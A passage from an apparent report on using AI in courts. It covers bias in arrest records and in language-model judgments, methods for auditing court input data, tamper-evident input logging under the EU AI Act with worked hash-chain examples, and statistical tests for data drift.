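The real pattern for violent crime is less simple than in the earlier example of unequal recording, which assumed that heavy patrols give one neighbourhood longer arrest records. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 American states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The data includes incidents that led to no arrest, so the researchers could calculate how often a known offence led to one.

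Police arrested 56% of the white offenders and 42% of the Black offenders. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), and small for murder and rape. Arrest records for violence would therefore understate offending by Black people more than offending by white people, which is the opposite of the usual worry. For drug and traffic offences, which police actively look for, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. A data field that counts all arrests together can therefore contain opposing biases.

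Location explained much of the gap. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city, arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders. A man who commits three simple assaults that come to police attention has about a 41% chance (0.74³) of avoiding arrest for all three in Memphis and about a 10% chance (0.46³) in Nashville, assuming that the three outcomes are independent. In either city, a clerk who compared his record with the police file would find it correct.

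Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations but can't tell from their data which is right. Police may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The data also leaves out crimes that nobody reported and may include wrongful arrests. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the size and even the direction of the racial difference depended on which crimes they included. A court therefore can't correct arrest records with a standard adjustment for race. It would need to know the offence and the place, and even then the adjustment would be rough.

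### What language models do with better filings

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) recounts that researchers had shown by 2024 that language models used to grade chatbot answers tended to favour longer ones. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes an earlier finding that such models preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones. Those results concern older models and non-legal text, so they are mainly useful for deciding what to test.

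Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested newer models on legal arguments. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so that a competent lawyer could defend either answer. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model set-ups then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so if advocacy made no difference, each advocate should have won half the time. On average, the stronger advocate in a pair won about 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the deciding model. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

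Courts want good arguments to win, so this result alone does not prove a fault. To separate legal content from style, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. In all eight direct comparisons, the same advocate did better with the summary than without it, so content matters. But the summary barely narrowed the gap between strong and weak advocates, which suggests that style matters too. The advocates were models, not lawyers or unrepresented tenants, but a lawyer's brief and a tenant's half page probably differ more than two models' arguments do.

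A party who files nothing may be even worse off. In another test, each model first decided the case from the facts alone. It was then given, in a fresh prompt, an argument only for the side it had decided against. The large commercial models changed their answers in 7% to 19% of trials, and models with openly available weights did so in 72% to 93%. Suttle and Lillis expect many legal users to prefer open-weight models for security reasons.

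Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Some of that is noise, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. If it gives its usual answer with probability q, two independent runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). With no arguments in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro on its larger thinking budget gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two identical runs would disagree in up to 15% of cases, or as few as 8% if its answers vary on only some of the questions. Noise alone could therefore explain its 11% reversal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same budget, gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so identical runs would disagree in 3% to 6% of cases, and noise is unlikely to explain its 18% reversal rate. Repeating the full prompt in the original order would have been a better control.

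### Changing one fact about a defendant

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, changed facts about the people and the proceedings instead of the arguments. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, found the sentence that mentioned a fact such as the defendant's sex, and replaced it with an alternative. Doing this for 65 attributes produced 177,100 versions of the case facts, and they asked language models to choose a prison term for each.

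Fourteen of the 15 models had more significant differences in sentence length than chance would explain. Where sex made a difference, women generally received shorter terms, and where household registration did, rural defendants received longer ones. Hu and colleagues note that studies of human judges have found both patterns. More accurate models were more biased, perhaps because they had learned real sentencing habits, including unfair ones.

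The models performed poorly, missing the real sentence by more than five years on average. Most were small or mid-sized, and developers have since released far more capable ones. The researchers altered stated attributes, not names, so their results cannot show whether a model would infer a defendant's ethnicity from a name and treat him differently.

A speaker's dialect can affect a model's output even when the text does not state a personal attribute such as race. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes a test that varied the dialect of a text while keeping its content the same. Models developed in ten institutional and national contexts associated African American English with words such as "shady" and "aggressive". The test did not use legal documents, and a model that makes such associations might still summarise testimony fairly, but a court has good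 reason to check this before relying on the model.

### Measuring bias in a court's own files

To compare error rates, an auditor draws a random sample of recent cases from each group. A checker who doesn't know the groups compares each input with its source, such as a judgment or a recording. The auditor then counts the cases in each group that have at least one error. She also notes which way each error pushed the output, because errors can be equally common in two groups but help one and harm the other. For recordings, the checker must understand the speaker's dialect. If a typical Philadelphia court reporter typed the reference transcript, it would contain many of the mistakes the auditor is looking for.

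This kind of audit can show unequal error but not unequal recording, because the Memphis man's blank record matches its source. To detect unequal recording, the court needs outside information about offences that led to no arrest, such as victim surveys or the incident reports that Fogliato and colleagues used.

Missing-data rates are easier to compare, since a program can count blank fields, unreadable pages and "[inaudible]" marks in every case. If 12% of one group's files lack the outcome of an earlier arrest and only 3% of another's do, the court knows which field to investigate first. The rates don't show why the outcomes are missing, or whether they were convictions or dismissals. The count is also useless if the software fills gaps by itself. Some programs might enter "no earlier conviction" whenever a search finds nothing, which would make a failed search look the same as a clean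 record.

A paired test measures how a change in the input affects the system's output. The tester copies the file of a closed case, changes one feature that should not matter, such as a party's name or the order of the exhibits, and runs both versions. To test the effect of writing quality, she could rewrite a tenant's half-page submission in fluent prose and ask two lawyers to confirm that the facts and arguments are unchanged.

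Some outputs will differ by chance, but those differences should help and harm the party about equally often. Suppose the tester changes the name in 200 files and 40 of the draft rulings change, 30 for the worse for the party and 10 for the better. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in only about one in 450 such tests, while a split of 21 to 19 could easily arise by chance.

Because everything else in the file stays the same, a lopsided result is good evidence that the changed feature caused the difference. It shows that the system would respond if the court's real files differed in that way, but not that those files are biased. Passing the test can also be weak evidence that a system is unbiased. Risk instruments don't use race as an input, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, so changing a defendant's recorded race would never change his score. But they typically use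 age, and Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones, so scores can still differ by race. The tester must also decide which features are irrelevant, which is partly a legal question. When Hu and colleagues tested occupation, they recognised that they had to leave out bribery cases, where a defendant's job may properly affect the sentence.

### How many cases an audit needs

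Suppose that input errors affect 2% of cases in one group and 6% in another. The court wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, which statisticians call 80% power, and it accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists. The number of cases it must check in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With error rates of 0.02 and 0.06, the formula gives 373 cases per group, and a slightly more careful version gives about 375. The auditor would expect seven or eight faulty cases in the group with the lower rate and 22 or 23 in the other.

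A court that sees 20 cases a month from the smaller group needs about 19 months to collect 375 of them, even if it checks every one. By then the police or the software may have changed. If the court stops after three months, it will have 60 cases from that group and will probably find no significant difference between the groups, but this would be weak evidence that its data is unbiased.

Larger gaps take fewer cases to find. Telling 2% from 12% takes about 100 cases per group, or five months of cases. Five courts of the same size could pool their cases and finish the original audit in under four months, although pooling might hide a fault that affects only one of them. A court that compares 20 fields separately at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if no real gaps exist.

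### Recording ethnicity in order to measure bias

A court can compare error rates by ethnicity only if it knows the ethnicity of the people in its sample. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, distinguish between using a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, to evaluate a system and using it to make decisions. They describe an investigation of the lending company Upstart, which began with a 2020 agreement between the company, a civil rights organisation and a law firm. The investigators measured the difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants, then looked for a model with a smaller difference. But they rejected methods that would have let race influence the model's behaviour.

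Critics of recording such attributes can object that any stored list of defendants' ethnicities, religions or disabilities is dangerous, because someone could leak it, a later government could use it for another purpose, or the judge could see it. A court can reduce these risks by collecting the attributes only for the audited sample, storing them apart from the case files, and deleting them once the auditor has the totals. It should also withhold figures for very small groups, because "one error among three deaf defendants" almost identifies the person.

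Recording the attributes doesn't guarantee good data either. In the FBI data, police often left the ethnicity field empty, and almost every Hispanic victim appears as white. If a court asks people to describe themselves and lets them refuse, those who trust it least may be the most likely to refuse, and their records may also be the least reliable.

If courts collect no data on attributes such as sex, people harmed by errors have no way to prove a pattern. Ignoring an attribute can also be unfair. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that treating convicted women like convicted men can overestimate women's risk of reoffending.

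Some monitoring avoids the dispute over collecting sensitive data. A court already knows who has a lawyer, so it can measure unequal presentation without collecting any, and paired tests can use invented attributes. But measuring error rates by ethnicity requires data on people's ethnicity. Guessing it from names or addresses adds errors, so asking a sample of people is probably the best option.

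### "Representative" data in a single case

Article 26(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control is "relevant and sufficiently representative". "Relevant" is fairly easy to apply, because someone else's medical report does not belong in the file. "Representative" normally describes a sample that resembles the population it came from. That meaning fits training data, for which the Act also uses the word, but one person's case file is not a sample. If her history is unusual, a court cannot improve the file by making it more typical.

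The Act doesn't define "representative", but deployers could sensibly apply it at two levels. Within a case, the file should represent the dispute, with both parties' submissions, all the exhibits and the current version of each document. Across cases, the inputs should capture different groups about equally well and resemble the inputs the provider designed the system for. A court could give its drafting tool a complete file every time and still have unrepresentative inputs across cases if the transcripts contained three times as many errors for speakers of one dialect.

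How much a court must do depends on its control over the data. It chooses its microphones and transcription software, so it can do a lot to reduce unequal error in transcripts. It can reduce unequal presentation by giving tenants without lawyers a form that asks for dates, photographs and rent receipts. It has no control over whom the police arrest. If arrest records are biased, a court could choose an instrument that counts only convictions, but some of the bias would remain because people aren't convicted of offences for which the police never caught them.

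## Recording what the system received

Every check in the last two sections requires that someone kept the inputs. The researchers who checked PATTERN, the US prison risk tool, had to fetch paper forms because staff had not stored the answers digitally. The researchers could have read the answers directly from an input log, a stored record of what an AI system received, when, from where and in what form, linked to the output it gave.

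### A log entry for the bail score

For the man with the dropped shoplifting charge, a sufficient entry might look like this (the details are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Field values | Pending charge: yes. Missed court date: no. Under 23: no. Earlier conviction: yes |
| Source of "pending charge" | Shoplifting arrest of 3 March, record version 1, last updated 4 March |
| Search | By name and date of birth; one person found |
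| Time | Data retrieved 9 September, 9:14; score calculated 9:15 |
| Operator | Pretrial officer 27 |
| Corrections | None |
| Versions | Formula 2.1, scoring software 5.0, local release policy of January |
| Output | 4 points, high risk |

The man's lawyer could spot the problem in a minute. The arrest record has not changed since the day after the arrest, and six months without an update on a shoplifting charge is reason to call the prosecutor.

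The entry has to store the field values themselves, because databases overwrite them. If the note about the dropped charge reaches the court on 10 September, the field will change to "no", and anyone who follows a link to the live record could then think the system had received the right answer all along. An officer who corrects a value should add a new entry with the old value, the new one, the reason and her name, and leave the first entry unchanged. The search terms matter because a search that fails, or finds a stranger with the same name, can produce values that look ordinary.

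### A log entry for the draft ruling

A language model receives far more material, and several programs may change it on the way.

| Item | Why the court needs it |
|---|---|
| Original files, with page counts and fingerprints | To establish which version of each document the judge uploaded |
| Extracted text, page by page | To find losses such as the missing line on page 212 |
| Retrieved passages and their ranking | To see which parts of a long file reached the model |
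| The judge's prompt, as typed and as sent | Software may have replaced names or added words |
| The provider's standing instructions | They can affect what a summary leaves out |
| Model version and settings | The provider may update the model between two drafts in one case |
| Output | Running the model again may not reproduce it |
| The judge's edits | To see whether a mistake in the draft reached the ruling |

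A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It identifies the deposition that the judge uploaded, but the court also has to keep the text extracted from it. If an auditor extracts the text again two years later, better software may pick up the line that the first extraction missed, and she would wrongly conclude that the model had received it.

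The log should record the text immediately before it enters the model. When a tool runs on the provider's computers, the court can record the request it sends and the answer it receives. Only the provider can record the standing instructions and any passages its own search added, so the court has to ask for those in the contract.

A court can record a judge's edits by comparing the tool's last draft with the signed ruling. This comparison gives the net changes, which are enough to trace a mistake, so the court does not need to record her keystrokes.

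A version number is useful only if someone has recorded what it refers to. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that American government agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" documenting each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A court could do the same, and thousands of log entries could point to one dossier. Caputo also wants a test for when an update changes the rule a system applies, and so requires a new procedure. A court that quietly raised the high-risk threshold from 4 points to 5 would be making that kind of change.

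### How a chain of hashes exposes changes

Kroll and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that logs are ordinary files, so someone can rewrite them to describe events that never happened. People who break into computer systems commonly do this to hide what they did. Organisations usually respond by restricting access to the log or sending it to a separate machine. But a court employee or provider who wants to hide a mistake may be one of the people with access. A hash chain can make their changes to the log visible, although it can't prevent them.

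A cryptographic hash is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length, called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same code, but changing even one comma gives an unrelated one. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the code or find a second file with the same code. In a hash chain, each log entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, so its own hash depends on every earlier entry.

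Here is a chain of three bail scores that uses a simplified hash. Each entry's input data is four digits, which show in order whether the defendant has a pending charge, has missed a court date, is under 23 and has an earlier conviction (1 for yes, 0 for no). Each hash is the remainder after adding the previous hash to the input data, squaring the sum and dividing by 9,973.

| Entry | Input data | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
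|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0110 | 0 | (0 + 110)² = 12,100 | 2127 |
| 2 | 1001 | 2127 | (2127 + 1001)² = 9,784,384 | 871 |
| 3 | 0001 | 871 | (871 + 1)² = 760,384 | 2436 |

Entry 2 belongs to the man with the dropped charge. Suppose he complains, and an employee tries to hide the stale entry by changing 1001 to 0001.

1. If the employee changes only the input data, a checker who recalculates the hash gets (2127 + 1)² = 4,528,384, which leaves 642. The stored hash is 871, so verification fails at entry 2.
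2. If he also replaces the stored hash with 642, entry 2 passes. But entry 3 still gives 871 as the previous hash, so verification fails at the link between them.
3. If he rewrites entry 3 as well, its previous hash becomes 642 and its own hash becomes 4556. Every entry now passes.

The third forgery can be detected only if someone outside the court holds the original final hash, 2436. The court therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to a body it doesn't control, such as a national archive or a bar association. If it does so every evening, the employee can rewrite a day's entries unnoticed only until that evening.

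The toy hash has fewer than 5,000 possible results, so a forger could find matching inputs by trial and error. SHA-256, a widely used hash, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody has found two inputs that produce the same one.

Checking one case in a chain is awkward because the checker has to work through other people's entries. A Merkle tree avoids this. The court hashes each of the day's entries, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, is left. With entries A, B, C and D, the root is the hash of AB's hash joined to CD's. To prove that B is in the log, the court hands over B, the hash of A and the hash of CD. Anyone can recalculate the root from these and compare it with the one the archive holds, without seeing the other three entries. For a court with 600 entries a day, the proof needs only ten hashes, because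 the number of entries covered doubles at each level and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Publishing the root every day and including the previous day's root in each new tree combines the two methods. The archive receives a few dozen characters a day, which reveal nothing about any case. If the log no longer matches one of those roots, the checker also knows which day to examine first.

### What an unaltered log leaves open

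An unaltered log proves what the system received, but not that it was true. The man's entry, "pending charge: yes", would pass every check above. The log identifies the record and the date it was last updated, but someone still has to call the prosecutor to confirm that the charge is pending.

Hashing also cannot detect an entry that was never written. Kroll and colleagues note that a program logs only the events its programmers told it to log. To check completeness, the court needs a count from another source. If the hearing list shows 412 bail hearings with a score in March and the log has 409 entries, three are missing. For a language model, the provider's bill may give the number of requests. Numbering the entries also helps to find gaps, but only if the software assigns each number before any step that might fail. If a judge pastes a filing into a private chatbot, neither the court's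 log nor its provider's bill will include it.

Investigators may also want to replay a case by giving the logged inputs to the system again. A points formula always gives the same result for the same inputs, so if the log holds 1001 and the formula gives 4, the score on the judge's screen should be 4. This also makes the forger's task harder, because the altered data, 0001, gives a score of 1.

A language model may give a different answer each time because it normally chooses its words partly at random. Fixing the random choices reduces the variation but may not remove it, since small differences in the computers' arithmetic can change which word the model chooses. The provider may also have withdrawn the model. Kroll and colleagues describe preserving the whole environment in which a program ran as "unwieldy", and they wrote before today's language models, which may need a room full of specialised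 computers, were in use.

Repeated runs can still show whether the input or the model caused a mistake. If the supervisor's admission appears in none of 20 runs on the logged text but in 19 of 20 on the complete text, the lost line almost certainly caused the omission, even if none of the 40 answers matches the original word for word.

Randomness creates another problem, which Kroll and colleagues describe for automated decisions in general. An official can run a program repeatedly until it gives the result he prefers, and it is very hard for an honest official to prove that he hasn't. A judge could request ten drafts and keep the one that favours the employer. Judges are entitled to reject bad drafts, so ten runs are not proof of impropriety. But a log that contains only the last draft would omit the other nine, including any that pointed out a weakness in the ruling.

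### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after its release, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The article does not list what a court's drafting tool or risk score should record.

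It does set minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a police database. The logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Because inputs are required only when the search finds a match, a log could meet the minimum without containing the face of a wanted man whom the system failed to recognise.

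Times, user names and error messages don't seem to be enough for a court system's log, though a provider might argue that they are. A court must ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, and it must monitor how the system operates. It can do neither well if it doesn't know what the system received. Nobody yet knows how regulators will read the article, since the duties don't apply until December 2027, so a court buying a system now should specify in the contract what the log must record.

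The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires providers to keep any of these logs that are under their control, and paragraph 6 of its *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. If a tool passes its requests to another company's model, a business that is neither the tool's provider nor its deployer may hold part of the record, so the contract has to cover that too.

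Six months is very short for a court. HMCTS took years to identify the fault that hid documents in English case files, and many appeals last longer than six months. But a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" should be longer for a system that helps decide cases. A sensible rule would be to keep the log until nobody can appeal or reopen the case, which could be decades for a criminal conviction.

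The logging duty also applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably doesn't cover a classifier that only sorts documents. If the classifier files an exhibit under the wrong case, the drafting tool's log will correctly show that the tool never received the exhibit. To find out why, the court would need the classifier's log, which may not exist.

### Two unfinished standards

Standards bodies are writing two documents to fill in the details. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the international technical specification, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and links it to the AI Act. In spring 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 reached the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 went out for comment. The standards bodies plan to publish the European versions in May and June 2027, about six months before the duties begin, but they have already missed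 earlier deadlines.

ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (November 2025) allows for most of the log described above. An entry can contain a timestamp, the component or person that produced it, the type of event, and the content, which may include input and output values. Entries can come from messages between users and the system, and from the system's use of stored or external data, which would cover retrieved passages. The draft also describes integrity checking as ensuring that log data is accurate, complete and free from tampering.

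Most of this is optional, however. Providers choose which events to log according to risk, and they must explain and justify their criteria. According to the draft, developers often can't know what is worth logging until a system is in use. *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, lists error codes, severity levels, failed operations and retry attempts in its December 2025 summary of the draft's requirements. Those help when software breaks down, but a stale charge produces no error code because the software is working normally.

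The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has a similar emphasis. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The bail score would pass that test, since the approved formula added up the points correctly and was used for its intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention whether the man, or even the court, can check his data.

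Two details in the draft are more helpful to a court. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. An arrest that still has no recorded outcome after 90 days could count as an event, and an alert about it might have prevented the wrong bail score. The draft also requires that if a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs last until somebody can identify the harm and its cause. CEN counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, and weeks spent in jail cannot be undone, so courts have a good case for keeping logs far longer than six months.

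These drafts are hard to compare with what courts already do, because CEPEJ's catalogue of court technology does not show which tools keep an input log or whether anyone could detect a change to that log. Adding those two questions to the catalogue's online form would be an easy way to find out.

### Judges' deliberations

Judges may object to the log more strongly than providers do, since a prompt can be as private as a conversation with a law clerk. Confidentiality lets a judge test an argument, change her mind and write a bad first draft without having to defend any of it. Judge Rodriguez's request for the weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument might look like bias to the plaintiff, even if the judge then asked for the weaknesses in the employer's.

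One reply is that a record of the prompts often exists anyway. A judge who uses a commercial service sends her prompts to a company, which may store them for its own purposes. A court gains control over the record if it keeps its own log and forbids the provider to keep another. The comparison with a clerk is also imperfect, because a clerk can remember and explain which documents he read, while there may be nobody to ask after a session with a language model.

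These replies do not fully resolve the worry that logging will discourage judges from using the tool freely. A judge who knows that the court will keep every discarded draft may stop asking the tool to argue against her own view, which is one of its best uses. She may also switch to a private chatbot on her phone. Strict logging could then leave the court with less information than a more limited log that judges would accept.

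The best compromise is probably to log the documents openly and seal the record of the judge's deliberation. The open part of the log would list the files, extracted text, retrieved passages and model version for every session. These don't reveal what the judge thought of the material, although a passage found by a pointed question may hint at it. Prompts and discarded drafts would go into a sealed part that the judge controls and nobody can open without an order from a higher court. The open part could still prompt speculation, for example if it listed 14 sessions on the night before a ruling. To limit this, the court could publish the date of each session without the time and keep the number of drafts under seal.

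### Sealed files, deletion and cost

A log that copies every filing would also put child protection reports, medical records and informants' names into a second database, perhaps with weaker security than the first. For documents, the court can avoid this by keeping only the fingerprint and a reference in the log and leaving the file in the case-management system under its existing restrictions. The extracted text should be kept in that system too, because it is as sensitive as the original.

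Data protection law may later require the court to delete some of this material, but a hash chain works only if nobody removes an entry. The court can resolve most of this conflict by storing the fingerprints separately from the content. It can then delete a report and keep its fingerprint, so the chain remains intact and the log still shows that a document of that date existed. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, which proposes a way to keep government records with secret contents, combines "accountable deletion" with a guarantee against backdating. Nobody can check whether a report was accurate after it is deleted, so the court should not delete it while an appeal is possible.

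ISO/IEC acknowledges that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down. Storage is a small part of the cost. A thousand pages of extracted text take up about 3 megabytes, so 5,000 sessions a year with files that long would need only 15 gigabytes. Making an old case-management system keep earlier versions of its records and paying people to read the log cost much more. A court with little money could start by logging the risk score, whose entries are tiny, and the files and extracted text for language models.

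### Proving something about a secret

Plain fingerprints protect long documents well but short entries badly. The bail score has four yes-or-no fields, so there are only 16 possible combinations. Anyone who saw the fingerprint could hash all 16 and find the one that matches. The remedy is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

1. The court generates a long random number for the entry and keeps it secret.
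2. It hashes the input data together with the random number, and puts the result in the public chain.
3. If the man later challenges his score, the court gives him the data and the random number. He hashes them himself and compares the result with the published one.

Until the third step, an outsider can't learn the data from the hash, because they would have to guess both the data and the random number. The court can't later claim that the system received different data, because it would have to find other data that gives the same hash. If the court destroys both the data and the random number, no one can ever use the hash to check what the system received.

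Commitments make tiered access practical. With separate envelopes for the field values, the documents and the prompts, the court could open one for a party, another for an auditor and a third only for a higher court. A later section covers the legal question of who may demand which envelope. In a blog post about their work, *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), Kroll and colleagues argue that oversight often needs only partial transparency, provided the public information is mathematically tied to the secret information.

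The protocol is mainly meant to ensure procedural regularity, which means that everyone faces the same rule and nobody designed it to disadvantage a particular person. The court or provider commits to the formula before it knows whose cases will come up. For each score, it then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement about hidden values is true without revealing them. Here, the statement would be that the committed formula, applied to the committed inputs, gave this score. According to *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a summary of a talk on this protocol, the resulting audit logs let the public verify that every decision followed the same policy.

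This could have helped Glenn Rodríguez, who found an error in his COMPAS form but could not show that it mattered because the weights were secret. If the company had committed to its formula, it could have calculated the score he would have received with the correct answer and proved that it had used the real weights. One recalculated score would reveal little about the formula, though the results of many similar requests might eventually give it away. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, so the method suits points formulas, which involve little arithmetic. A language model performs billions of operations for each word, so a proof covering a whole draft ruling would take a great deal of computing.

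Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code. The Memphis man who escaped arrest three times illustrates her point. A court could commit to his blank record and prove that it had applied the same formula to him as to everyone else, and his score would still be lower than that of a Nashville man who had done the same things. A court that seals its log therefore needs a way to open it to an auditor looking for such disparities.

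## Drift in the cases a system sees

A court can also use an input log to check whether the cases it receives today still resemble those on which the provider validated the system. If they don't, the system may do worse than it did in testing. This change, called drift, can happen even if the records are correct and represent every group equally well, because police, lawmakers, lawyers and defendants keep changing what they do.

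### Three kinds of change

As before, X stands for the values a system receives. Y is the outcome it is built to predict, such as a missed court date. "Old" marks the cases at the time of validation, and "new" marks those arriving now.

- The inputs change: P_new(X) ≠ P_old(X). A housing court opens an online portal, and many more tenants file without a lawyer.
- The outcome becomes more or less common: P_new(Y) ≠ P_old(Y). A crime wave raises the number of rearrests.
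- The outcome changes for people with the same inputs: P_new(Y | X) ≠ P_old(Y | X). After a bail reform, the court sends text reminders, and fewer people with a given record miss their hearings.

The three are linked, because the overall frequency of an outcome is an average over the kinds of people who come to court:

P(Y) = Σ P(Y | x) × P(x), summed over all possible inputs x

So P(Y) cannot change alone. Either different people are arriving, or similar people are behaving differently, or police are treating them differently.

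The portal changes the mix of filings the system receives, P(X), but a leaking roof that justified a rent reduction last year still justifies one. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A drafting tool may do worse, however, if the provider tested it on lawyers' briefs and it now receives phone photographs with two lines of text.

A crime wave may take the form of label shift, in which more people reoffend but reoffenders' records look the same as before. Suppose a court releases 1,000 people and police rearrest 200 of them. The score had rated 60% of those 200 as high risk, and 25% of the other 800. Police therefore rearrest 120 of the 320 high-risk people (37.5%) and 80 of the 680 low-risk people (11.8%). A year later, rearrests rise to 300 per 1,000, but the score still rates 60% of the people rearrested and 25% of the others as high risk. Police now rearrest 180 of 355 high-risk people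 (50.7%) and 120 of 645 low-risk people (18.6%). The odds of rearrest have risen by the same factor in both groups, about 1.7, so multiplying all the predicted odds by 1.7 would correct the score.

The bail reform is harder to correct for. Reminders might cut missed hearings from 30% to 18% among people who have missed one before, but only from 10% to 8% among everyone else. The odds of missing a hearing fall by about half in the first group and by about a fifth in the second, so no single correction factor fits both groups, and the court would have to estimate the weights again.

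### Drift that a law intended

Drift is different from input error and input bias, and lawmakers may even have wanted it. Suppose a legislature erases old convictions for possessing cannabis. Before the law, 600 of 1,000 released defendants had a conviction on file. Police rearrested 25% of those 600, compared with 10% of the other 400. The law clears the records of 150 of the 600, and police rearrested 20% of those 150.

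The group without convictions now has 550 members and 70 rearrests, a rate of 12.7%. The group with convictions has 450 members and 120 rearrests, or 26.7%. Both rates have gone up, although nobody is behaving differently and the total is still 190 rearrests. The rates rose because the people who changed groups were more likely to be rearrested than the group they joined, but less likely than the group they left. An auditor who saw only the two rates might wrongly conclude that total rearrests had risen.

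A fault can also look like drift. If a software update stops exhibits from reaching the case file, the average number of documents per file will fall, and a drift test will detect the drop. Such a test might have exposed the fault that hid documents in English case files, if the fault began abruptly enough to show.

### Choosing the reference sample

Every drift test compares incoming cases with a reference sample, a set of past cases that represents normal conditions. The provider's validation sample is the obvious choice, but it may not resemble the court's own cases. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of the Ohio Risk Assessment System, whose developers used a sample of 452 Ohio defendants, although jurisdictions across the United States adopted the tool. A court in another state needs to compare its cases with the Ohio sample to see whether the score ever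 suited its defendants, and with cases from its first year using the tool to see what has changed since.

The reference sample should stay fixed. If a court compares each month only with the month before, a share that rises by one point a month will never look unusual, even though it rises by 24 points in two years. It also helps to compare the same seasons, since December's arrests may differ from July's every year.

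### One change and two verdicts

The simplest tests use one field. For example, a court could sort defendants into three bands by number of earlier convictions and compare its latest 200 cases with the reference sample.

| Earlier convictions | Old share | New share | Cases expected | Cases found | Part of index | Part of chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 100 | 80 | 0.022 | 4 |
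| One or two | 30% | 30% | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Three or more | 20% | 30% | 40 | 60 | 0.041 | 10 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 200 | 200 | 0.063 | 14 |

The population stability index, which comes from credit scoring, adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over the bands. By convention, analysts treat a total below 0.1 as stable, so an index of 0.063 raises no alert. The chi-square test adds up (found − expected)² / expected over the bands. With three bands, chance alone produces a total of 14 or more only about once in 1,100 samples (p ≈ 0.001), so this test does raise an alert.

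The two measures give different results because the index measures the size of the change, while chi-square measures how unlikely that change would be by chance, which depends on the number of cases. With the same percentages in 50 cases, the index would still be 0.063, but chi-square would be 3.5, and chance produces a value at least that large about one time in six. With 2,000 cases, chi-square would be 140.

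For modest changes, chi-square is roughly the index multiplied by the number of cases, so the 0.1 line is stricter for courts with fewer cases. With three bands, a court with 60 cases will cross it by chance about one time in 20, while a court with 2,000 cases almost never will. Even when nothing has changed, the index averages about (bands − 1) / cases, so a field with 20 bands and 200 cases would average about 0.095.

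In the worked example, the court should conclude that the change is almost certainly real and moderate in size. The court can't tell from either number whether the change matters. If police still rearrest 10%, 20% and 40% of the people in the three bands, the overall rearrest rate rises from 19% to 22%. The score remains right for each band, and the court sees 50% more people in the top one. But if the extra convictions come from a database merger that counted some of them twice, the scores are wrong. The court could probably find out which is true by checking 20 of the 60 files in the top band.

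The calculation also treats 50%, 30% and 20% as exact. If they came from a reference sample of only 200 cases, they would be subject to random variation too. A chi-square test that allows for this gives a statistic of 6.2 instead of 14, with p at about 0.04. A court should use as large a reference sample as it can.

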